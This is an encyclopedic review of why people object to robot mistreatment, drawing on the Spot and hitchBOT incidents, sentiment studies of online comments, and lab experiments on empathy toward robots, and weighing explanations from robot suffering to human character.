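# Public empathy toward mistreated robots, and whether it is concern for the robot or for human character

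## Two incidents and the question they raise

Robot mistreatment means treating a robot in ways that would count as abuse if done to a person or an animal, such as kicking, insulting or dismembering it. Most studies call it "robot abuse". People who see it often object, and some feel sad or guilty, although most people say that robots feel nothing. Psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction have studied this reaction since the 2000s, and philosophers disagree about whether the mistreatment is really wrong. The reaction drew wide public attention in 2015, after a company released a video of its employees kicking a robot dog and someone destroyed a hitchhiking robot in Philadelphia.

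### Spot

On 9 February 2015 Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company that Google had bought in 2013, released a video of a new four-legged robot named Spot. The robot weighed about 160 pounds (73 kg), and a battery powered its hydraulic legs. In *Spot Is Boston Dynamics' Nimble New Quadruped Robot*, Ackerman (2015) complained that the video came with a four-sentence description. It covered where Spot could operate, its power, its sensors and its weight, but not what it was for. The Independent's *Robot dog* said the US Army wanted Spot to carry weaponry, but this was the reporter's own claim.

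The purpose of the kicks is clearer. A man kicks Spot in the side, and its legs scramble but it stays upright. Erripis (2015), in *Introducing Spot, a new smaller 4-legged robot from Boston Dynamics*, called this the company's "usual" trick, a demonstration of balance also done with earlier robots. The video ends with an assurance that no robots were harmed in making it. Even so, the reporter for The Independent thought that Spot seemed to cower for a moment and that its whirring sounded a little like whimpering, but attributed the cowering to projection and the balancing mechanism.

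The video passed three million views. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) reported that people on Reddit found it "rude". One user knew Spot was "not sentient" but expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. On Twitter, one viewer asked what the poor robots had ever done to the company, and another felt sorry for Spot because it looked so much like a dog.

Journalists also looked to the animal-rights group PETA (People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals). An early version of the CNN story, in WTKR's *Google wants you to kick its robot puppy* (2015), noted that PETA had not yet commented. The later version includes its statement. PETA said it dealt with real animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident". It added that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a dog, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence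 inappropriate". The International Business Times wrote that PETA had "slammed" the video, which is much stronger than the statement. PETA objected to the idea of the violence without saying why the idea is bad, and it did not treat Spot as a victim.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was blunter. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) quotes his answer to CNN: "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." He attributed the sympathy for Spot to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things, and thought the kick was an impressive test because most robots would have fallen over. In the same interview, as paraphrased on the blog Robot Monkeys, he cautioned that people who get used to abusing lifelike things may become more willing to abuse things that do feel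 pain.

A year later, Boston Dynamics showed a man with a hockey stick pushing its humanoid robot Atlas. *Robot Lovers Say 'Stop the Abuse!'* (Darrow, 2016) described a similar stir on social media.

### hitchBOT

Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith, communication researchers at Canadian universities, created the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in 2013 as a mixture of social experiment and performance art. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *hitchBOT*, they wanted to reverse the familiar worry about trusting robots and ask, "Can robots trust humans?" The robot could not travel on its own. It had a plastic bucket for a body, pool noodles for limbs, an animated LED face under a cake cover, and an arm it could raise to ask for a lift. It could hold a basic conversation, and a GPS device reported its position. Zeller said in the BBC's *Can you murder a robot?* that they made it the size of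 a child so that people would trust it and want to help.

In the summer of 2014, strangers drove hitchBOT from Halifax, on the Atlantic coast, to Victoria, on the Pacific. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues report in *How do we feel when a robot dies?* that the trip covered more than 10,000 kilometres in 26 days and that the robot was not damaged. A couple took it camping, and a First Nations community gave it a name meaning "Iron Woman". By the end it had about 95,000 followers across three social networks, nearly all of whom would never meet it, and Fraser and colleagues remark that it had become something like a celebrity. A second hitchBOT toured Germany in February 2015 and the Netherlands in June.

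That second robot set out from Marblehead, Massachusetts, on 17 July 2015, with "San Francisco or Bust" written across its head. It travelled about 500 kilometres. In the early hours of 1 August, as it sat on a park bench in Philadelphia, someone tore off its arms, broke its legs, pulled out its electronics and took its head. Its camera, which took a picture about every 20 minutes, did not photograph the attack. Two YouTube pranksters, the last people seen with the robot, released apparent security footage of the attack and later admitted faking it. Nobody has identified the culprits, and the robot's creators said they had no interest in finding them or pressing charges.

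*The Death and Lives of hitchBOT* (Smith and Zeller, 2017) describes what followed: obituaries in the press, tributes from cartoonists and musicians, tears from children and adults, and much abuse aimed at Philadelphia. Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people treat robots, had expected something bad to happen to hitchBOT sooner. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) quotes her as being more surprised by the "outpouring of sympathy", some of it in tweets that apologised to the robot directly.

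The team had encouraged people to speak to hitchBOT in this way by running its accounts in the first person, and its last tweet included the line "my love for humans will never fade". DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015) quotes a similar message from the project's website, about bad things happening to good robots. Followers had therefore lost a character they had read about for a year, as well as a machine. Zeller told the Associated Press that she was most concerned for the children who loved hitchBOT, and her team did not plan to release its last photograph, to spare them (*Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly*, 2015).

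### The terms of the dispute

Sharkey judges whether kicking Spot is unethical by whether Spot is sentient. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, which a dog has but a toaster lacks. Philosophers use the term "moral patient" for a being that can be wronged, so that how others treat it matters for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient even though it cannot yet wrong anyone. Many people think sentience is what makes something a moral patient, but the two ideas are distinct, and some philosophers of robotics deny that being a moral patient depends on sentience.

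A direct duty is owed to the being that is treated well or badly. If dogs are moral patients, a man who beats his dog breaks a duty to the dog. An indirect duty concerns one being but is owed to someone else, or to oneself. A house-sitter who lets the plants die wrongs the owner, not the plants. Someone who thinks that Spot feels nothing but that kicking it is still wrong most likely has an indirect duty in mind, whether or not they would call it that. They may also just have a feeling that it's wrong, with no duty in mind.

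The feeling can be either empathy or sympathy, which everyday speech does not distinguish. Empathy is sharing what another seems to feel, as when a viewer winces as the boot lands. Sympathy is concern or pity for another, as when a viewer feels sorry for "poor Spot" without sharing any pain. Many robot studies measure sympathy under the name "empathy." The difference matters here because a person can wince before forming any view about the robot, whereas pity usually involves at least a rough idea that something is bad for the one pitied.

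### Five explanations and what they predict

Perhaps people object because they think the robot suffers. If so, those who attribute more pain to it should object more, and anyone persuaded that it feels nothing should stop objecting. The abuser's reasons should make little difference to how much people pity the robot, since a kick would hurt as much in a balance test as in a fit of temper. Some people do act as if robots can feel pain. Darling told the BBC about a woman who, in an experiment with small bug-like robots, took out a robot's batteries so that it could not feel pain.

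This explanation is harder to test than it looks, though. Psychologists have found that people attribute more capacity for pain to a being whose mind is in doubt, such as a robot or a person in a vegetative state, when someone harms it on purpose. They call this the harm-made mind. So if concern for a robot correlates with the belief that it can feel pain, the belief may have produced the concern, or watching deliberate harm may have produced the belief.

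The reaction may also be automatic and require no such belief. A dog's shape, a stagger or a whimper would trigger the same response as a real dog, even in people who know they are looking at a robot. If so, concern should be strong for a robot that cries and weak for a silent box, and it should be similar in people who disagree about whether robots have minds. People should also readily disown the feeling when asked. The Reddit user with the twinge of guilt fits this explanation, as does an older case in The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*. Genie Boutchia felt guilty that her robot dog Lila got less playtime than the other two animals in her home. She felt guiltier still when a buyer offered $850 for Lila, so she kept the robot, though she accepted that it had no feelings.

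Experiments that vary only the robot's cues cannot settle the question. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University found most people would happily shake a silent robot but chose a boring task instead once the robot made pitiful sounds. Either an automatic response or a belief that the robot was in distress would produce that result, so a researcher cannot tell which it was without also asking people what they think the robot feels.

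Two further explanations place the wrong in the human. The first, the corrupting claim, is that mistreating robots makes a person crueller. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, who worried that people who abused animals would form "cruel habits" and go on to treat other people badly. Someone can object for this reason even if they are certain that Spot feels nothing. They should mind repeated abuse more than a single kick, abuse of a lifelike robot more than abuse of a printer, and cruelty for fun more than a safety test. An engineer checking a robot's balance is not practising cruelty. The claim is causal, so evidence that mistreating robots doesn't make people crueller should weaken their concern. Monash Lens argues that the evidence often goes against the claim.

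That evidence does not count against the revealing claim, which is that mistreating a robot shows or expresses a bad character whether or not it changes that character. Darling raised this claim with the BBC as a question about what a willingness to be cruel to a robot reveals about a person. The answer depends almost entirely on the abuser's motive. A single private kick that affects no one reveals bad character if the kicker enjoys the thought of hurting something, but the same kick reveals little if the kicker is testing a balance system. Sharkey has faced what sounds like this judgement. He once banged the head of a robot seal, made for the care of elderly people, against a table at a conference to show how silly it is to treat machines as living things. "People were calling me a monster," he said. They were condemning him, but we can't tell from the word whether they also thought the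 seal was in pain.

The last and simplest explanation is that people may object on behalf of owners, makers and others who lose something. If so, their concern should depend on who owned the robot, what it cost, who was attached to it and whether the owner agreed to the treatment. It should disappear when owners kick their own robot without damaging it, and it should be about as strong for any other object of equal value to the same people. Zeller's worry about the children fits this explanation, and so do some of the mourning tweets that Fraser and colleagues found, which regretted the loss of hitchBOT only as equipment in a science project.

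Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of one person. A viewer may flinch automatically, then explain the reaction as concern about the engineer's character. The viewer may sincerely believe this even if it didn't cause the flinch. Disbelief in robot pain is evidence against only the first of the five explanations. To tell the other four apart, researchers need to vary the robot's cues, the abuser's motive, or the owner's consent.

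Given these predictions, the Spot video is the more informative of the two incidents. The company kicked its own robot for a practical reason, and the robot walked away, so concern for property doesn't explain the reaction. A complaint about character has little basis beyond the smiles that CNNMoney noticed on the employees' faces. The main remaining explanations are a belief that Spot could suffer and an automatic response, and the comments from viewers who said Spot was not sentient suggest an automatic response.

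The hitchBOT case combined nearly every feature that might explain the public's reaction. The attackers had no evident purpose, the robot belonged to someone else, it looked like a child's toy, and thousands of people were fond of it. Fraser and colleagues, who measured the emotional language of the tweets, judged the reaction too intense for simple property damage. That is plausible, but people also grieve over vandalised statues and burnt churches, and nobody compared hitchBOT with an equally loved object that had no face. Unlike with Spot, the public never saw hitchBOT react to an attack. If the public's response was automatic, an image of a dismembered body must have triggered it, helped by a year of attachment.

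Küster and colleagues studied the question outside comment threads by paying 160 people to watch one randomly chosen video each. The videos showed Spot or Atlas performing normally, a human mistreating Spot or Atlas (with a hockey stick, for instance), or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. People who saw the mistreatment did not rate either robot as reliably more conscious than the other, yet they thought Atlas more deserving of compassion and protection. This is at most a hint that concern doesn't simply follow the mind people attribute to the robot, because the clips differed in more than the robot and the researchers call the result preliminary.

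Participants in the same study who had seen the mistreatment rated the human's behaviour from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The average was 3.13 for Atlas and 3.91 for Spot, but the difference became only marginally significant after controlling for participants' gender. People recruited to watch were close to neutral on average, and almost exactly at the midpoint for Spot, which suggests that the online outcry came from the more upset part of the audience. The revealing claim also predicts leniency toward engineers who have an obvious reason for what they do, but viewers who care nothing for robots would give the same ratings, and the study had no video of someone hurting Spot for fun for comparison.

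## What people wrote online about mistreated robots

The news stories about Spot and hitchBOT quoted only a few posts each, and journalists can usually find outrage online if they look for it. Researchers have since analysed tens of thousands of posts about mistreated robots. The posts lean negative whatever the robot's shape, but it is much harder to tell what upset people.

### Tweets about hitchBOT

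Fraser and colleagues started with 188,082 tweets that mentioned hitchBOT's Twitter account between May 2014 and November 2015. They removed plain retweets, exact duplicates, the robot's own tweets, and tweets in languages other than English, French, German and Dutch. That left 63,632 tweets, including 45,287 written after the robot was destroyed. Two of the five authors had created hitchBOT.

To measure emotion, the researchers used a word-emotion lexicon, a list of 14,182 words that crowdworkers labelled with any of eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and as positive or negative. A program skips very common words, looks up the rest, and calculates what percentage of the words it finds in the lexicon carry each label. The lexicon links "shame" to disgust, for example, so a tweet that includes "what a shame" adds one disgust word to the count,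 whatever its writer meant. The researchers pooled all the tweets from a period before calculating the percentages, so the results describe the period's vocabulary, not any one person's mood. A second lexicon scored each word from 0 to 1 for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the word is.

After the attack, anger words were 4.7 times as common as before, disgust words 3.8 times and sadness words 3.6 times. Fear and surprise also rose, while joy and anticipation fell. Mean valence dropped from 0.67 to 0.55. Trust words rose slightly too, but the researchers found that the program had counted trust words in ironic tweets about "the city of brotherly love" and in tweets that called hitchhiking "not safe". A similar error had made people seem unusually disgusted during the German trip, because the lexicon translated *schade*, which mostly meant "what a pity", as "bummer", a disgust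 word.

Some of the change would have happened even if nobody had minded the attack. Even a neutral report that vandals destroyed hitchBOT contains a very unpleasant word, and "destroyed" was by far the most common such word, with 3,061 uses. Anger words increased by a larger ratio than sadness words. This may be because people were thinking more about the vandals than about the robot, or just because anger words were rarer to begin with.

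Fraser and colleagues also claim that people saw the destruction as morally wrong. Their evidence is a list of the most frequent unpleasant words, which includes "murder" (413 uses), "shame" (214), "wrong" (178), "blame" (127), "terrible" (124) and "crime" (101). Together these make up about 1% of the 116,752 words the program scored after the attack. Including rarer moral words would raise that figure, but some uses of "shame" shouldn't count, because "what a shame" usually expresses regret, not blame. Nobody coded the tweets by hand for moral judgement. The list is decent evidence that some people condemned the act, but it doesn't show how many, or whether they thought the vandals had wronged the robot, its makers or the children who followed it.

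One person who celebrated hitchBOT's destruction on Twitter called the robot "he", described him as smug and said he deserved to die. Some people who mourned hitchBOT described it only as equipment. So people can talk about a robot as if it were a person without caring about it, and the reverse. Fraser and colleagues compare this with a 2003 study by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman, who analysed 3,119 forum posts about the robot dog AIBO. Most users wrote about AIBO as if it had mental states, but only 12% wrote that it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated. Even the talk of mental states may be playful, since people also call a battery "dead" without thinking it was ever alive.

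### YouTube comments on robot abuse

Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, analysed a larger set of posts. In May 2025 they searched YouTube for phrases such as "robot abuse" and "robot bullied" and chose 13 videos. They dropped one that had only 169 comments, which left 103,413 comments.

About three-fifths of those comments came from two Boston Dynamics demonstrations, the 2016 Atlas video and a 2018 test of a robot dog. Roughly another quarter came from six short videos by a channel that films food delivery robots. Most of these videos show someone following a robot and insulting it. The largest remaining source was a clip of the streamer Kai Cenat and his friends kicking a humanoid robot. The Daily Dot's *‘It’s built like a small child’* (2025) reported a backlash against Cenat, which concern for someone else's property can't explain, because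 he had bought the $70,000 robot himself.

Tolj and colleagues used six programs to sort each comment as positive, neutral or negative:

- VADER is a word list with added rules for slang and emojis.
- Two versions of Twitter-roBERTa are language models that their developers trained on tens of millions of tweets and adapted to classify sentiment.
- Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small general-purpose language models, which can follow written instructions about what to count as negative.

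To check the programs, two people separately labelled 900 of the most-liked comments. They agreed on only 682, or about three-quarters. On those 682, the general-purpose models matched the human label 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 63 to 72% for VADER and the Twitter models. This comparison probably overstates the general-purpose models' advantage, because the researchers wrote those models' instructions after the labelling and included examples from the same 900 comments.

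All six programs agreed on only 27,427 comments, or 26.5%, partly because they treated science fiction differently. Many people joked that the robots would remember the abuse and take revenge. The researchers had instructed the general-purpose models to label such comments negative, while VADER and the Twitter models mostly labelled science-fiction references neutral. Sarcasm, emojis and phrases such as "I'm dying" were also difficult to label, for people as well as the programs.

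The remaining comments were therefore mostly blunt, and they were overwhelmingly negative. Requiring all six programs to agree probably exaggerated the negativity. VADER divided the comments about equally among the three labels, the Twitter models used mainly neutral and negative, and the general-purpose models used mainly negative. Negative was the only label that all six used often, so it was the easiest for them to agree on.

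The type of robot made very little difference to the sentiment of the comments. Tolj and colleagues measured the association between the two with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). It was 0.032 for comments where all six programs agreed, 0.061 where the three general-purpose models agreed, and 0.085 where VADER and the Twitter models agreed. In that last set, neutral comments slightly outnumbered negative ones for robot dogs, and only delivery robots had clearly more negative comments than neutral ones.

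Concern for delivery robots is hard to explain as an automatic response to a lifelike body, since a delivery robot is basically a box on wheels. But these robots had LED eyes and names, and the names seem to have mattered. Among the comments on which all six programs agreed, the phrase "feel bad robot" (presumably "feel bad for the robot" without the small words) appeared about 18 times per thousand comments for humanoids and 12 for robot dogs, but only 3 for delivery robots. "Poor Austin", about a delivery robot of that name, appeared 35 times per thousand. People may have pitied Austin because of his name, much as they pitied other robots because of their humanlike or doglike bodies.

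The robots are hard to compare because the mistreatment differed between them. People kicked or pushed the humanoids and robot dogs, but mostly insulted the delivery robots.

Comparing the videos by the person's motive would have been more useful than comparing them by robot type. Both Atlas and Cenat's robot are humanoids, but an engineer pushes Atlas to test it, whereas Cenat and his friends kick their robot for fun. If people object to mistreatment because of what it reveals about the person, comments about Cenat should be much harsher than those about the engineer. Tolj and colleagues recognise that viewers may excuse a kick that is part of a test, but they pooled the two videos and didn't report sentiment for each. They note that the most-liked comments on the demonstration videos were mainly about the brief abusive moments, although much of the Atlas video shows the robot doing other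 things.

### What a negative comment can mean

Tolj and colleagues' labels can't support their conclusion that most of the comments express concern for the robots' well-being. The instructions for the general-purpose models put pity, sadness, discomfort, moral condemnation, anger at the abuser and fear of robot revenge all under "negative". A comment pitying Atlas, one calling the man with the hockey stick a bully and one predicting that Atlas will take revenge on him would therefore all get the same label. Only the pitying comment is clearly about the robot's welfare. The comment about the bully could come from worry about human character or from a belief that he hurt Atlas, and the one about revenge is mostly about what might happen to people.

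Jokes make the sentiment of comments harder to classify. The most frequent phrase in the comments classified as positive was a line from *The Simpsons* that welcomes "our new overlords", which doesn't express approval of the abuse. VADER and the Twitter models labelled many uses of "robot lives matter" neutral, while the general-purpose models labelled many of them negative. A human reader might also be unable to tell whether the writer was pleading for robots or mocking people who do.

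Online jokes also change quickly. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) described how "clanker", a joking slur for robots, went viral on TikTok and Instagram that summer, weeks after Tolj and colleagues collected their comments. The same videos might now attract a different mix of pity and mockery.

The people who comment are also a small and unusual group. The two Boston Dynamics videos together had about 75 million views and 63,000 comments, or roughly one comment per 1,200 views. Someone who watched a kick and felt nothing had little reason to comment, and commenters may have copied the tone of earlier comments. The hitchBOT tweets have a similar bias, because the sample includes only people who mentioned the robot's account.

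In *It is really interesting how that small robot impacts humans*, Łupkowski, Danilewicz and colleagues (2022) hand-coded comments about Vector, a fist-sized home robot. They found that Reddit and YouTube users expressed different mixes of attitudes toward it.

Better software would sort the jokes more accurately, but it couldn't identify a reason the writer never gave. To learn those reasons, researchers have to ask people, as *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) did.

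### Ratings from people who did not choose the video

The study by Küster and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because its participants didn't choose what to watch and answered the same questions whether or not they cared. Its two mistreatment clips were the Boston Dynamics videos that most of Tolj and colleagues' comments came from. Participants rated the robot's consciousness, capacity for pain, experience (feelings, desires, fear) and agency (planning, remembering, communicating). They also rated whether it deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm.

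Across the normal and mistreatment clips, people rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas (3.45 versus 2.72 on a seven-point scale) and also rated it higher on experience and agency. But the mistreated Atlas drew more compassion than the mistreated Spot. Küster and colleagues conclude that people's moral concern for a robot may be partly separate from how conscious they think it is. They see this as support for relational ethics, the view that a robot's moral status depends on how it relates to us rather than on inner properties such as consciousness. One of them, David Gunkel, is a leading defender of that view.

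The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Spot was rated more conscious than Atlas only by people who saw it unharmed, in a clip where it opens a door. The difference disappeared among those who saw mistreatment. People may still have been more protective of Atlas for another reason, perhaps its human shape. But only about 65 people saw either mistreatment clip, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in perceived consciousness.

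The researchers had predicted a harm-made mind effect, but they found none overall, and participants rated Spot as *less* conscious when they saw someone mistreat it. Participants thought Atlas deserved more compassion when they saw it mistreated than when they saw it performing normally, but they did not attribute detectably more mind to it.

People associated robots more strongly with words such as "scary" and "dangerous" after watching Spot or Atlas than after watching a Roomba. This analysis combined the normal and mistreatment clips, so the mistreatment may not have caused the difference. Even so, the result suggests that the same viewer could write both a pitying comment and a fearful one.

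The pain ratings are the most direct evidence on whether people object because they think the robot suffers. They averaged 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas, close to the bottom of the scale, with no significant difference between the robots. Most participants evidently did not believe either robot could feel pain, so a belief that the hockey stick hurt Atlas is unlikely to explain why they wanted to protect it.

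## Emotional responses to watching a robot being hurt

Unlike online comments, which come only from people who chose to react, laboratory experiments use viewers chosen by psychologists. The psychologists show these viewers someone hurting a robot and measure their responses using questionnaires, bodily arousal or brain recordings. People respond to a mistreated robot, usually less strongly than to a mistreated person or animal, and more strongly when the robot looks alive. But most samples are small, and none of these methods directly measures what viewers believe.

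### A tortured toy dinosaur

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed volunteers two videos of Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur. The American Scholar describes the videos and puts the number of volunteers at 41. In one video, a person chokes and beats Pleo while it cries. In the other, someone strokes and feeds it while it sings, purrs and babbles. Some volunteers had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the rest had never seen it.

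The volunteers showed more physiological arousal, the bodily activation behind the fight-or-flight response, during the torture video. Afterward, they reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. Whether they had played with Pleo beforehand made no difference.

The arousal is useful evidence because people can't easily fake it to seem kind. But the torture video also included crying and violent movement, which might raise anyone's arousal, whatever they thought of Pleo. The experiment had no video of someone beating an ordinary object with cries added, so it can't separate concern for the robot from a reaction to unpleasant noise. Playing with Pleo had no effect, but this is also weak evidence against attachment, since ten minutes with a toy is very different from following hitchBOT for a year.

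Another team later filmed the faces of 62 people as they watched videos of Pleo, and viewers again reported feeling worse after the torture video. Their faces also showed more of the movements that usually accompany unpleasant feelings.

### Brain responses

The first team's next experiment, published in 2014, scanned only 14 participants using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to estimate brain activity. This time the videos showed someone treating Pleo, a person or a box either affectionately or violently. All three were green (the person wore green clothes), according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*.

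The researchers found no difference between viewers' brain responses to the person and to the robot when the treatment was affectionate. When it was violent, the responses differed, and viewers also reported more distress for the person. Later writers sometimes fail to separate these two results. The review *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* cites the similar activation to support the idea that people use their empathy circuitry in response to robot pain, but the responses to the violent videos differed. The similarity for affection is also uncertain, because a study of 14 people can detect only large differences.

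In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of the response. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and can separate events a fraction of a second apart. Fifteen students, 12 of them men, looked at photographs of a human or robot hand. The painful pictures showed, for example, a knife cutting a finger, while in the others the knife was a short distance away.

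Suzuki and colleagues found that painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, for both human and robot hands. The effect was large (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.68). Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, they found a pain effect for human hands (0.34) but no significant one for robot hands (0.06). They suggest that viewers found it harder to take a robot's perspective. However, the direct test of whether the two effects differed was not significant (p = 0.079), and they advise treating this result with caution.

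The later response is also hard to interpret as empathy. On some trials, the researchers asked the students to judge whether a picture was painful, to keep their attention on pain. Earlier research had found that this late response shrinks when viewers don't attend to pain. It may therefore partly reflect sorting pictures into "painful" and "not painful", which a person could also do with a drawing of a hand. A control picture of a knife cutting a glove would have helped test this. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as the human one, so the result may not apply to robots with grippers or wheels.

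A newer experiment found no pain response. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle piercing the skin or casing. They measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Activity there did not differ between human and robot faces. But it also did not differ between faces with and without the needle, even for humans, so the experiment does not show that people feel equal empathy for both. The result suggests that these effects can easily disappear, though it isn't a failed replication of Suzuki and colleagues' study, which used different pictures and a different measure.

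Chin and colleagues found that people who said they become anxious when others are in distress responded more to the needle on both human and robot faces. This link appeared at one of 20 measuring positions and for one of four questionnaire scales, and the researchers acknowledge that analyzing each scale separately raises the risk of a false positive.

In another experiment cited by Chin and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed people faces with pained or neutral expressions and identified some as patients and others as humanoid robots. Viewers said they understood and shared the robots' pain less than the patients'. Activity in the left temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people's mental states, also increased less in response to the robots' pain. The robots looked human, so the viewers' responses probably depended at least partly on what they believed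 they were looking at.

### Which victims people feel sorry for

Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008), in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, found that participants who saw people mistreat robots empathised more with human-looking robots than with mechanical-looking ones. The team reported the same result from an online experiment with 120 people and four robots. They measured empathy by asking participants how sorry they felt for the robot. According to Tolj and colleagues, another researcher has objected that this question measures sympathy rather than empathy.

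Human likeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because people can feel sorrier for a cat than for a human. Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues (2021), in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?*, showed 163 Italian students seven two-second clips. Each showed a man pushing, kicking or throwing a person, a cat, one of the robots Atlas and Spot, a small wheeled robot, a smartphone or a Rubik's cube. The students felt worst about the cat, and they felt worse about victims that resembled living things than about the wheeled robot or the objects.

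Sympathy for the robots was mild. On a six-point scale of how sorry they felt, women averaged 2.84 for Spot and men 2.09, and both groups averaged below 1.5 for the wheeled robot. People who used a Roomba felt sorrier for the wheeled robot than people who didn't (2.00 versus 1.34). This suggests familiarity matters, but the researchers tested many kinds of familiarity, so the difference may be due to chance.

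The students also rated how they imagined each victim felt, on nine-point scales:

| Victim | Unhappy (1) to happy (9) | Relaxed (1) to activated (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Spot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Atlas | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Wheeled robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |

Mattiassi and colleagues conclude that viewers felt bad when they watched the clips but attributed bad feelings only to the cat and the human. If so, people can be upset by a robot's mistreatment without believing that the robot feels bad. But the happiness ratings don't support such a clear division. Spot's average was much closer to the human's than to the smartphone's, and the researchers found no significant difference between Spot and the human. It is safer to say that Spot and Atlas fell somewhere between living things and objects.

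Averaged over all seven clips, the students rated their own arousal at 4.64 and the victims' at 3.53, so they felt more agitated than they thought the victims were. Sharing the victims' feelings doesn't easily explain this extra agitation, but anger at the man or surprise at a sudden kick would.

The cat's high ratings may reflect its vulnerability more than its species. The clips also differed in what the man did and how much of him was visible. The students watched them together in classrooms, in only three orders. A fairer test would show every victim being kicked in the same way.

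Other experiments had similar results. One with 265 participants, more than in most of these studies, found weaker emotional and empathic responses to a robot than to a human. *Brain Response to a Humanoid Robot in Areas Implicated in the Perception of Human Emotional Gestures* reports less activity in some emotion-related brain areas when a robot acted out disgust or anger than when a person did, although nobody was hurting the robot. The bodily evidence can be weak. In *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments*, the researchers lost the data of 7 of their 24 participants and found only a marginal difference in skin conductance between watching an embarrassed human and watching an embarrassed robot.

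### How people can feel for something they think feels nothing

The writer in The American Scholar showed a friend a video of a washing machine shaking itself to pieces around a lump of metal. The friend felt sorry for it and asked why it deserved to be destroyed, though he presumably didn't think washing machines suffer. Psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations of how people can feel sorry for something they don't think can suffer, and these lead to different predictions about robots.

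In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed, in a theory known as "computers as social actors", that people apply social rules to machines that show social cues, even though they know the machines aren't people. In one experiment, people rated a computer more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. On this account, people respond to Pleo's cries out of habits they learned with crying creatures. A robot's voice, face and lifelike movement should therefore affect people's reactions more than their opinions about robot minds do.

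The strongest version, known as the media equation, is that people respond to machines just as they respond to people. The 2014 scans count against it, since viewers responded more strongly to violence against the person than against Pleo, and so do experiments in which people are more willing to harm a robot than a human. The original effect may also depend on how new the technology is, as Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and did not find the effect. A weaker version, that people apply some social rules to some machines, is consistent with these findings, but it doesn't explain why people pity a robot as well as being polite to it.

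**Pity for fictional characters.** In 1975 the philosopher Colin Radford asked how readers can pity Anna Karenina when they know she doesn't exist. Pity seems to require a belief that someone is really suffering, so Radford concluded that the emotion is irrational. Kendall Walton replied that readers take part in a game of make-believe in which Anna suffers, and that their feelings belong to the game. Catrin Misselhorn, whom Mattiassi and colleagues cite, similarly thinks that empathy with objects involves a kind of "imaginative perception". A viewer might see Pleo's movements as an animal's struggles and respond to the imagined animal.

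If people respond to robots as they do to fictional characters, then a name and a life story should increase concern, and a reminder of the robot's motors should reduce it. The sympathy for hitchBOT and for Austin the delivery robot fits this account. The students' responses in Mattiassi and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain, because a two-second clip leaves little time to enter a story. Unlike a fictional character, Spot is also a real object that the man in the video really does kick. The public protests, however, are compatible with the fiction account, since readers also protested when Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes.

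**Alief** is a term the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced in 2008 for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. Her examples include visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who believe that the glass will hold them but tremble anyway. An alief combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. Someone watching the Pleo video might see a hurt animal, feel horror and want to make it stop, even while completely certain that Pleo feels nothing.

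The Reddit user's twinge of guilt could be an alief. If so, the response should be fast and should barely change with the viewer's opinions. But Wu and colleagues' results suggest that beliefs change at least its size. The EEG evidence on its speed is ambiguous. Suzuki and colleagues found the clearest response to robot hands after half a second, which they attribute to slower, more controlled processing. They also found an earlier difference between painful and harmless pictures, at around 200 milliseconds, for both human and robot hands. That difference went in the opposite direction from the one in previous research, so it is poor evidence either way.

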